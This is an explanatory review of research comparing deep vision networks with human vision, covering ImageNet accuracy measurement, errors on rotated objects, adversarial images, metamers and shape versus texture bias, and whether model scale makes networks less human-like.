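# Human-unlike errors in deep vision networks and the effect of scale

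## Vision networks, scale and fair comparison with people

Deep neural networks (DNNs) are computer models made of many layers of simple units, with connection weights learned from data. Since 2012 they have dominated image classification, the task of naming what a photograph shows, and the best of them now do it about as accurately as people. They also make mistakes that look bizarre to people. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a network that labelled an overturned school bus on a wintry road as a snowplough. Vision scientists have argued for a decade over what such errors mean. A newer dispute is over whether networks become less like people as they get bigger.

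Thomas Serre, who leads a vision research group at Brown University, has described strange failures in deep networks and a misalignment with human vision that "seems to worsen as models grow in scale". He wrote this in the abstract of a talk at MIT, *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures* (2025). Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) made a more guarded claim in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. They reported that on three benchmarks the match between networks and primate vision has levelled off, and in some cases fallen, as networks reached human accuracy.

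These errors matter to neuroscientists, who use the networks as models of the visual system and had hoped that better engineering would keep giving them better models. They also matter in practice, because someone who supervises an automated system tends to watch for the cases that would trouble a person, such as fog, glare or a half-hidden object. If the system fails elsewhere, the supervisor is watching the wrong cases. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a related habit among researchers, who read human strategies into a network's behaviour because their own vision is their reference point. Extending that from researchers to supervisors is an inference, though it seems a modest one.

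### How an image classifier learns

A classifier starts with random weights. It takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label. The training algorithm compares those scores with the correct label, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. It repeats this over a very large number of images. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) explain in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that the network learns which features are relevant from the training data alone, so a background that reliably appears with an object can be as useful for predicting the label as the object itself.

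The standard data set is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that range from chihuahuas to crossword puzzles. The usual version has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 held-out ones. "ImageNet accuracy" is the share of test photographs that a network labels correctly. AlexNet, the network that started the current era, cut the error rate in the 2012 ImageNet competition to 16.4%, from 25.8% the year before. These are "top-5" error rates, which count an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

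AlexNet is a convolutional network (CNN). A CNN applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so a filter that responds to fur will respond wherever the fur appears. Later layers combine these responses over larger areas. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine information from each patch with information from the others, so even its first layer can relate distant parts of the image. Wichmann and Geirhos date the shift from CNNs to ViTs to about 2020.

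### Three senses of scale, and accuracy

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters (the learned weights), the amount of training data, or the training compute, which is the total arithmetic done in training. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and learned from the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs; Wichmann and Geirhos mention a later model trained on 3.6 billion images. Compute rises with the other two and with the number of passes over the data. The three often grow together, but a developer can also train a small network on a billion images, or a huge one on ImageNet only.

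Accuracy is a result, and developers can raise it without changing any of the three. Serre gave an example in the same talk. His students trained HMAX, a model of the visual system older than AlexNet, on ImageNet, where it reached about 40% accuracy. Increasing its size by widening the first layer brought it to roughly 65%, about AlexNet's level. A further gain, to about 75%, came mostly from adding the design and training techniques that the field had accumulated since then.

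Serre's graphs have ImageNet accuracy, not network size, on the horizontal axis. Each point is a different published network, and the networks differ in architecture, data and training method. A downward slope means that the more accurate networks in the collection resemble people less, but it does not show that adding parameters or data caused the difference.

Linsley and colleagues tested this directly by splitting their networks into a less accurate and a more accurate group and using analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation each factor accounts for. In the less accurate group, networks with larger training sets better predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the late stage of the primate visual system most closely tied to object recognition. In the more accurate group, no feature of a network's design explained the differences, including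 its number of parameters or layers, the diversity of its training data and its architecture. This fits poorly with the wording of the talk abstract, because if size drove the decline, one would expect to see its effect in this group. The test could have missed an effect, because size, data and method vary together in any collection of published models. Still, "worsens with accuracy" describes this evidence much better than "worsens with scale".

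### What can be aligned

In this literature, human–model alignment means how closely a network matches people in how it handles images, not whether it shares their goals or values. Researchers use the term for three different comparisons.

Researchers can compare networks with people on their errors, the features they use and their internal representations. Two observers who each mislabel 50 photographs out of 1,000 have the same accuracy, even if they have no mistakes in common. Agreement image by image, which researchers measure with a statistic called error consistency, is therefore a much stricter test than equal accuracy. Features are the parts of the picture that the answer depends on. People can mark the regions they find informative, and researchers can calculate how much a network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Internal representations are the patterns of activity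 that an image produces inside the network, which researchers compare with brain recordings or with people's judgments of which images are alike.

A network can do well on one of these measures of alignment and badly on another. Of the three benchmarks behind Serre's claim, two use recordings from monkey neurons and one uses feature maps, but none measures errors. Linsley and colleagues cite earlier work in which more accurate networks made more human-like errors. Whether alignment gets worse therefore depends on which kind is measured.

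### How accurate people are on ImageNet

Any claim that networks have reached human accuracy requires a measured human error rate, and for years that rate came from one person. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), an annotator who had practised on 500 images labelled 1,500 more with a top-5 error of 5.1%. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% of 258 wrong. In nearly half of those errors, the annotator had never considered the right label.

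Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year on a better measurement. They began with the scoring, because ImageNet gives each photograph one correct label and many photographs show several things. The only correct label for a picture of a desk with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse is "desk". Another photograph is labelled "picket fence", though a wedding party fills the foreground. Top-5 scoring, by contrast, is too lenient. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so an observer who can't tell them apart can list all five and be right on every turtle photograph.

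Three of the researchers therefore reviewed all 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 published networks had made on about 40,000 images, and marked each one right or wrong. Under the resulting multi-label scoring, an answer is correct if it matches any valid label for the image. About 18% of the ImageNet images they reviewed had more than one valid label. The typical network scored 8.9 points higher under multi-label scoring than under single-label scoring, and 7.4 points lower than under top-5 scoring.

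The ranking of the networks hardly changed, so single-label scoring does little harm when comparing networks with each other. It does more harm when comparing them with people, because a network trained on ImageNet can learn which of several objects the official label tends to name, and a person has little way of knowing. Some of the labels are also wrong, including at least 6% of those in the ImageNet validation set according to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021).

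Five of the paper's authors then trained for the task and labelled 2,000 images over 28 days. Half the images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers closely followed the original procedure. The participants could consult a written guide and 100 sample photographs of every category. The multi-label accuracies (in per cent) of the overall best and worst participants and of two networks were as follows.

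| Observer | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| Weakest person | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Best network (2020) | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-50, a common CNN | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |

On ImageNet as a whole, the best network scored in the middle of the human range, but networks and people made quite different mistakes. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, and on every part of ImageNetV2, the best network scored below even the weakest of the five participants. People made most of their mistakes on animals. All five missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, whereas 19 of the 27 images that all 72 networks missed showed objects. Only two images were in both groups.

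Networks have since overtaken people on overall score. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) re-scored the best participant at 97.4% on corrected labels and found that two newer networks scored higher, though the participant was still slightly better on objects. In Linsley and colleagues' collection, 111 networks (30%) fell within the human confidence interval and four exceeded it. "Human level" in these comparisons is based on only five experts and 1,000 ImageNet images. Shankar and colleagues expected that people with more training would score higher.

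### Conditions of a fair comparison

Shankar's participants could take as long as they liked. The median time per image was 26 seconds, and the longest was 40 minutes. A standard network makes a single pass from input to output. To bring human viewing closer to a single pass, Wichmann and Geirhos showed people each image for 200 milliseconds, followed it at once with a patch of visual noise to limit feedback within the visual system, and asked for a quick response. Unlimited time suits testing what people can do at all, while brief viewing suits studying fast, nearly automatic recognition.

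Viewing times can also be too short for a fair comparison. Adversarial images are pictures with small changes calculated to make a network mislabel them. In one experiment, people who saw such images very briefly made some of the same mistakes as the networks, and Firestone took this as a sign of hidden similarity. Wichmann and Geirhos object that the exposures lasted only 63 to 71 milliseconds, that the choice was between related categories such as dog and cat, and that people were right only about 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. People err easily under these conditions anyway. Their objection seems right insofar as the conclusion is about ordinary recognition.

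The available answers also affect the comparison. Some networks label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, but a network trained on ImageNet must pick one of its 1,000 labels. Firestone describes an experiment in which he and a colleague gave people a similarly restricted choice, and the participants picked the network's label more often than chance would predict. Practice affects human performance too, as the gap between the two early ImageNet annotators shows.

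All these conditions rest on a distinction that Firestone takes from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it shows in a given test. Infants drop their toys without apparent concern for gravity, yet they stare longer at objects that float unsupported, so they have the knowledge but lack the motor control to act on it. On this view, a difference between people and networks is interesting only if it remains when the test handicaps neither side.

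Funke and colleagues showed that such a difference can disappear when the test images are chosen differently. Earlier researchers had cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, human recognition fell by 71 percentage points on average, while the networks' fell by only 14. But the researchers had chosen those crops using human responses. When Funke and colleagues chose crops using a network's responses instead, its recognition fell by 99 points. This shows that a sudden drop isn't unique to human vision, but they tested only one network, with an unusual design restricted to small image patches, so the result doesn't settle how networks in general behave. People and the network still needed different fragments to recognise an object, which is a difference in the features they use.

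Firestone's example of a difference that survives fair testing also didn't hold up for long. A team that included Serre had found that CNNs could barely learn to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same or different. Funke and colleagues then got high accuracy on those problems by taking a larger standard CNN, already trained on ImageNet, and training it on 28,000 examples. With only 1,000 examples, the network still did worse on same–different problems than on spatial ones, but that comparison with people is also unfair because they come to the task with a lifetime of visual experience.

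A comparison can also make a network seem more like people than it is. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people. When they changed the width or colour of the lines, its accuracy fell to nearly chance. The network had probably not learned the human notion of a closed shape.

### A useful tool or an adequate model

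Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish between networks used as tools and networks used as models. A scientist may use a network as a tool to track animals in video or predict how a protein folds without caring whether it works like a brain. A model is a concrete instance of a theory and is itself the object of interest. In their view, an adequate model of human object recognition should predict people's responses to each image, including their errors, and help explain those responses, while a network that only predicts them is at best a statistical model.

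Serre's claim is possible because nothing in a network's training rewards it for resembling human vision, so it can become a better classifier and a worse model of human vision at the same time. Whether this has happened is a separate question. In 2023 Wichmann and Geirhos judged networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of human recognition, and called this a snapshot. They noted that newer networks made more human-like errors than AlexNet, and they expected further progress to narrow the remaining gaps. Serre described the opposite trend two years later.

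## Errors on ordinary, rotated and purpose-built images

The best networks make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, and nearly half of the mistakes counted against them on ImageNet are defensible answers or labeling errors. They do much worse on familiar objects in odd positions, and worse still on images designed to fool them. Later models have improved on all three kinds of image, though by very different amounts.

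### Mistakes on ordinary photographs

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, a panel of five researchers reviewed all 676 errors that a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters made on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs under multi-label scoring. The panel used a labelling guide and image search, and settled disagreements by discussion. In 298 cases (44%), they decided that the network's answer was right or arguable, or that the label was wrong. For example, the network had called a yellow car with no taxi sign a taxi. A landmark bridge in the background identified the city, and an image search showed that the same model of car was used as a taxi there.

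That left 378 real errors. The panel called an error major if a person who understood the categories would find it obviously wrong, such as labeling pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". Confusing two breeds of large white dog was a minor error. About 40% of the real errors (155) were major, so the network made major errors on fewer than one photograph in a hundred.

Most of the real errors (78%) were confusions between similar things, sometimes because the object had no category of its own. For example, the network labelled a chinchilla as a hamster because ImageNet has no chinchilla category. In another 14%, which the panel called spurious correlations, the network apparently relied on the surroundings or another incidental cue. It labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel, and the ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

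The panel then reviewed a slightly more accurate model called Greedy Soups (90.9% on ImageNet against 89.5%). It made 249 real errors, of which about 36%, or roughly 89, were major. That is over 40% fewer major errors than the first network made. The share of major errors didn't change significantly, so the better model made fewer errors of every kind, with no sign that the major ones were disappearing first. The direction of improvement is fairly clear, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

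The same researchers collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four top networks had made a major error. Most older networks, from AlexNet onwards, got between 10 and 25 of these right, while the 3-billion-parameter transformer got none. The transformer scored zero because the researchers had picked the photographs from among its failures, so the result does not show that AlexNet sees more like a person. A version of CoCa that was not used in the selection, and is more accurate than the transformer (91.0%), got 42 right.

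This kind of selection affects most of the experiments below. Images chosen or built because a network fails on them are evidence that it can fail where people don't, but they don't measure how often it fails on the images it would normally be given.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar positions

People mostly photograph objects from a few conventional angles, and networks learn from those photographs. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) turned and moved 3D computer models of 30 vehicles and street objects at random, then tested Inception-v3, a CNN with about 77% ImageNet accuracy, on pictures of them. The CNN recognised 83% of the pictures from ordinary viewpoints, but its accuracy on the median object was 3.09% in random poses. Rotating an object by only 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the CNN got right could change the label.

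Of the images that Inception-v3 misclassified most confidently, AlexNet also got 99.9% wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. Extra training on odd poses helped only with the objects used in that training. Training AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects cut its error rate on them from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it still misclassified seven new objects from familiar categories 89.2% of the time.

The 3% figure exaggerates the effect of rotation, because the researchers also varied distance, and the CNN's correct answers clustered where the object was close to the camera. Some of the failures were presumably on objects too small in the frame for anyone to name easily, but knowing how many would require human scores. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) point out that the earlier work on poses lacked a direct comparison with people, and they ran one in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing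 objects in unusual poses*.

The researchers rendered 51 objects from ImageNet categories without a background, each upright and in rotated poses. For each of the 147 images, observers chose between two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The wrong label came from the guesses of EfficientNet, the open network that had done best on odd poses in an earlier comparison. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and twelve others for 150 milliseconds, and a flickering pattern immediately followed each image. Everyone then repeated the task with no time limit.

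| Observer | Upright (% correct) | Rotated (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Image-only networks, mean of five | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

Rotating the objects did not reduce people's accuracy when they had time to look, about two seconds on average, but it reduced the accuracy of the five image-only networks by over 30 points. When people saw the images for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the networks, but on different images. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its legs, while most people still recognised it from its overall form. The networks correctly identified a jellyfish that resembled a lampshade, which people had trouble recognising at 40 milliseconds.

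The way the rotated images were selected makes the gap between networks and people look larger than it is. EfficientNet had failed on nearly half of them, and networks tend to fail on the same images. The five networks averaged 54.2% on that half, hardly better than guessing. They averaged 80.0% on the images EfficientNet had recognised, which are a fairer test. People were still close to 100% on those, so a real gap of around 20 points remains.

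Ollikka and colleagues conclude that, except for Gemini, neither architecture nor training set size made a difference. Their best image-only network had learned from 3.6 billion images but got only 70.1% on the rotated objects. This is weak evidence against scale, because all five networks were very large and the researchers had picked them for doing well on this task, which leaves little range for an effect to show. Their results for models that combine images with text also fit poorly with the conclusion. GPT-4o and SigLIP (an image–text matcher) both scored about 84%, well above every image-only network, and the two Gemini models came close to human performance.

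Later models seem to make this error less often. EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random rotations, while Inception-v3 failed on nearly all of Alcorn's random poses. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Alcorn and colleagues also moved the objects, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. These results don't show whether the improvement came from more parameters, more data, the addition of text or something in the training method.

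### Adversarial examples

The alteration in an adversarial image, or adversarial example, is not random noise. The attacker starts from a photograph x with the correct label y and looks for a change δ that makes the network's error as large as possible without moving any pixel value by more than a limit ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here f is the network and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The attacker calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, as the training algorithm does for each weight, and leaves the weights unchanged. A typical attack repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in whichever direction raises the loss, then brings any value that has passed the limit back to it. A targeted attack uses the same method to raise the score of a chosen wrong label.

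Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit on the change to each value is 8, about 3% of the range. Much smaller changes can be enough. In a well-known example, a network relabelled a panda as a gibbon after the values changed by less than 1. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) includes an altered picture of a bear that a network classifies as a truck, although a person can still plainly see a bear. An alteration built to fool one network often fools others, including some with quite different designs.

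This looks like the clearest difference between networks and people, and several groups have asked whether it is. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, ran the brief-glimpse experiment on which Firestone disagrees with Wichmann and Geirhos. They added a layer to each of ten CNNs to imitate the blur of the human eye, then built alterations that fooled all ten at once. They allowed changes of up to 32 levels, a large amount for this field. As a control, they turned the same alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps the amount of disturbance the same but makes the attack on networks fail.

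People made more errors when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues, whose first experiment has the same design and numbers of participants, report a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to build them, while the upside-down version changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

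Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the attack just spoils the picture in the places that matter. They made people choose between cat and dog for an image of something else, such as an aeroplane, that had been altered towards "dog". People picked the targeted animal more often than chance. Spoiling the picture wouldn't by itself favour that animal, so the alteration must carry some information about dogs that people can pick up. With no time limit, though, people generally still named the original object.

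In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) instead tested whether people can tell what a machine would call such an image. The restricted-choice result that Firestone cites comes from this paper's eight experiments on five sets of images, and it held even for patterns that earlier researchers had described as unrecognisable. It shows that the machine's answers aren't arbitrary to human eyes, but not that people are fooled, since someone can guess that a machine would call a striped pattern a school bus without seeing a bus in it.

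A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that even this agreement between people and networks was weak and varied a great deal between participants and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, made easier by the small number of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers and the method of attack, agreement dropped to near chance. The reply seems mostly right about how limited the original evidence is.

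Veerabadran and colleagues have the best evidence that people are sensitive to small alterations. They showed people two versions of one photograph side by side, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards another category, and asked which looked more like a cat. People could take as long as they wanted. Both versions came from the same photograph, so its original content couldn't explain a preference for one over the other. The alterations ranged from 2 to 16 levels, and even at 2 levels people were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version that the networks would have chosen.

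The effect was much smaller in people than in networks. At 2 levels, people's choices matched the attack on 52% of trials, while those of a network that hadn't been used to build the attack matched on 85.3%. That is 2 points above the 50% expected from guessing for people, and about 35 for the network. People also made few errors when they had to name the object, even at 16 levels. So people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, but these patterns only slightly bias people's forced choices between near-identical pictures, whereas they make networks misidentify the object.

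### Whether scale brings robustness

One defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how much this defence improves with more parameters and data. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. The best networks label close to 100% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but at the time the best published network got about 71% of the attacked test images right.

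They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, which an image generator had produced in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and of the training set. For artificial images as good as the real ones it reads:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E is what remains no matter how large N and D become, and it was well above zero. The formula predicts that accuracy will improve slowly and then plateau near 90%.

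According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network of 79 million parameters trained on more data beat it by about a point. With more computation, the researchers reached 73.71%, about three points above the previous record. Scale helps here, but very slowly. The researchers estimate that reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the day.

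Their estimate of the human level is less solid. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. They got about 64% right, roughly 25 points below their score on the same images before the attack. Their overall accuracy is 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau, if we assume they would have labelled all the other test images correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that the plateau is real and comes from images whose attacked version no longer shows the labelled object. They judged 727 images invalid for this reason, including some in which the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of the wrong animal.

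That explanation is plausible, and it means that the standard test counts some errors against networks that people would also make. But the close match between the two figures probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since it consists of three colleagues labelling images and an extrapolation far beyond any network trained so far. The comparison also favours people, because the attacker targeted the network, not them. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and people's to 96.46%, which leaves a gap of 17 points. This network had been adversarially trained on hundreds of millions of images.

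Veerabadran and colleagues cite two studies in which networks without adversarial training became more robust to attack as the training set grew. Robustness therefore rose with scale both with and without adversarial training, which is evidence against the idea that scale in itself makes networks less like people. Neither result suggests that a realistic increase in scale will close the gap between networks and people.

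### Metamers and controversial images

An adversarial attack finds small changes to an image that alter a network's answer, but one can also look for large changes that the network ignores. *MAME*, a study that searches for such images using human feedback, defines metamers as physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent. In human colour vision, for example, a screen's mix of red and green light looks the same as pure yellow light because the eye responds identically to both.

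The metamers of a network show its invariances, the differences between images that barely affect its response. To make one, a researcher gives the network a photograph and records the activity at one of its layers. The researcher then adjusts the pixels of another image, such as random noise, step by step until it produces nearly the same activity at that layer. The later layers then respond almost identically to both images, so the network gives them the same label. If people recognise the object in the new image, their vision and the network have similar invariances. If they see only noise, the network has discarded information that human vision needs.

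Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that the two kinds of network have different invariances, meaning that they ignore different changes to an image. A good classifier has to ignore some changes, such as whether a dog stands on the left or the right of the picture. Equal accuracy on photographs would suggest, but not show, that people and artificial networks ignore the same ones. The paper tested this with metamers, which are images that no camera would produce.

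Metamers are limited to examining one network at a time. Photographs are of little use for deciding which of two networks better models human vision if both label nearly all of them correctly. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes building images on which the models disagree. The researcher starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the two models confidently give different labels. People then label the image. They can't agree with both models, so every such image is evidence against at least one of them.

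Controversial images have a practical advantage over adversarial examples because they need no correct label, only people's answers. Adversarial examples depend on the altered image keeping its original label, which the invalid CIFAR-10 images show doesn't always happen. However, the method only ranks models, and the top-ranked one may still be a poor model of human vision.

Neither method produces an error rate to plot against model size. But a researcher could apply both to networks that differ only in size and see whether the larger ones had metamers that were more recognisable to people, or matched human judgments more often on images that the networks classified differently.

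### Ambiguous images

The methods described so far mostly look for images on which people and networks give opposite answers. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, instead used images that people themselves find ambiguous. These images are modelled on the duck–rabbit, a nineteenth-century drawing that people can see as either animal.

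The researchers made 300 new duck-rabbit images with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. The program turns a phrase into a list of numbers, and the researchers mixed the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit", varying the rabbit share, α, from 0.3 to 0.7. They also varied how strictly the program followed the text. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and answered "duck" or "rabbit". For eight ImageNet classifiers, the researchers compared the average probability of the duck categories with that of the rabbit categories.

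They then fitted the same S-shaped curve to people and classifiers:

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀)))

The value α₀ is the tipping point, the mixture at which both answers are equally likely, and β measures how abruptly the answers change around it. People's tipping point lay between 0.47 and 0.49, depending on how strictly the program followed the text. The classifiers' tipping points lay between 0.36 and 0.46, so they switched to "rabbit" while the mixture was still mostly duck. Most classifiers also switched more abruptly than people. A second set of pictures, half elephant and half rabbit, showed a similar difference with smaller biases.

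It's unclear how much of this is due to vision. The middle of the scale is a midpoint between two lists of numbers, and the picture made from it may not be half duck and half rabbit. The categories may also matter, because ImageNet's only ducks are the drake and the red-breasted merganser. A generic duck that looks like neither could push a classifier towards "rabbit" for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the classifiers' training or from the generated pictures.

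The test does not support a trend in either direction. Transformers, CNNs and a network designed to resemble the visual cortex all behaved much alike. AlexNet, the oldest of the eight networks, had the tipping point furthest from people's when the program followed the text loosely, and the closest when the program followed it most strictly.

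## Texture, shape and the assembly of parts

An image can also be ambiguous because its outline belongs to one object and its surface to another. Experiments with such images led to probably the best-known claim about deep networks and human vision, that networks recognise objects by texture while people recognise them by shape. Some of the largest models now come close to people on tests using these images, though other researchers have questioned whether the tests really measure how much a model relies on shape or texture.

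### A cat with an elephant's skin

Many researchers used to assume that a CNN recognises a car by combining edges into wheels and windows, and those into a car. Some results fitted badly with this assumption. For example, a CNN restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show any object's outline, still reached 70% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether CNNs rely more on shape or texture, using images in which the two point to different answers.

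They made the images with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another. A program records a CNN's activity in response to a photograph of a cat. For a close-up of elephant skin, it records only which of the CNN's filters tend to respond together, not where in the picture they respond. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image to match both recordings as closely as possible. The result has a cat's outline and an elephant's grey, wrinkled surface. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph a tabby cat with 71.1% confidence and the hybrid an Indian elephant with 63.9%.

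The researchers built 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories. They used only source pictures that all four of their CNNs labelled correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. In the instructions, the researchers didn't mention shape or texture and told participants there was no right or wrong answer.

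When people's answers matched one of the two sources, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figures for the CNNs were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. AlexNet was the least accurate of the four on ImageNet but the closest to people on this measure. A trend line drawn in 2018 would therefore have shown something like the decline that Serre describes, though later models reversed it.

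### How the score works

Shape bias is the share of shape-or-texture answers that follow the shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) writes it as:

B = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

The two counts are the numbers of images the observer labels by shape and by texture. That study reports the median across categories, so its figures may differ slightly from an overall percentage.

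The formula for shape bias ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose a model labels 1,000 images and gives 300 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 500 others. Its shape bias is 300/500, or 0.6. A model that gives 60 shape answers, 40 texture answers and 900 others also scores 0.6, although only 100 of its answers match either the shape or the texture. Shape bias therefore does not measure accuracy, and it can rise without the model getting better at recognising shape.

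One network can have a higher shape bias than another mainly because it gives fewer texture answers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a ResNet-50 to work out which way up a photograph was, then added a final stage that named the object. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on labels from the start. But it gave the shape answer on 14.2% of the images, hardly more than the other network's 13.5%. Nearly all of the difference came from texture answers, which it gave on 29.8% of the images, compared with 48.2% for the other network.

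In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) stored the weights of several ResNets at decreasing precision, from 32 bits down to 2, which gradually ruins a network. Shape bias went up even as ImageNet accuracy went down.

### Data, augmentation and size

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models on the cue-conflict images in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard CNNs, and several other departures from the usual approach also raised it, though no model reached the human level. Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported a shape bias of 87% for a version of ViT-22B, the largest vision transformer at the time. They put people at 96% and most models at roughly 20–30%.

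On this measure, the gap between people and the best models shrank from over 50 points to about 9 as models grew much larger. This is evidence against the general claim that scale makes networks less like people. But size may not be the reason the gap narrowed, because ViT-22B also learned from about 4 billion images and has a different architecture from the CNNs of 2018.

Other experiments changed shape bias substantially without changing model size. The 2018 team replaced the textures in every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76% to 60%, but training on both sets and then again on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to slightly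 above 76%.

Hermann and colleagues got much of this effect without paintings. They used data augmentation, which alters the training photographs at random so that the network rarely receives the same picture twice. The standard recipe crops each photograph, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, and small crops cut through outlines but leave textures such as fur or bark intact. Switching to central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random crops with added colour distortion, blur and noise raised it to 55.2%, and training for three times as long raised it to 62.2%. Over the whole series of changes, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

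That is a change of 43 points with the same network and the same 1.2 million photographs. The design of the network made much less difference. Replacing convolution with a form of attention, the operation that transformers use, left shape bias at about 20%. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had the highest score at the time on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks match primate brain recordings and behaviour. Its shape bias was 20.3%, so a network can score well on Brain-Score and still differ greatly from people in shape bias.

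Hermann and colleagues also found that texture-biased networks had encoded shape but mostly failed to use it in their answers. They trained a simple classifier to read the shape category of a cue-conflict image from the activity inside a trained network. The classifier was right 77.9% of the time with AlexNet's convolutional layers and 66.2% with a late layer of ResNet-50, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

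Whether shape bias rises with accuracy depends on which networks one compares. Among 16 good ImageNet networks with different designs and the same training settings, Hermann and colleagues found that the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. When they trained a single design with different augmentations, the networks with higher shape bias were less accurate. Kim and colleagues found the same reversal with newer networks. A trend line through a collection of published models could therefore slope either way, depending on how many differ in design and how many in augmentation.

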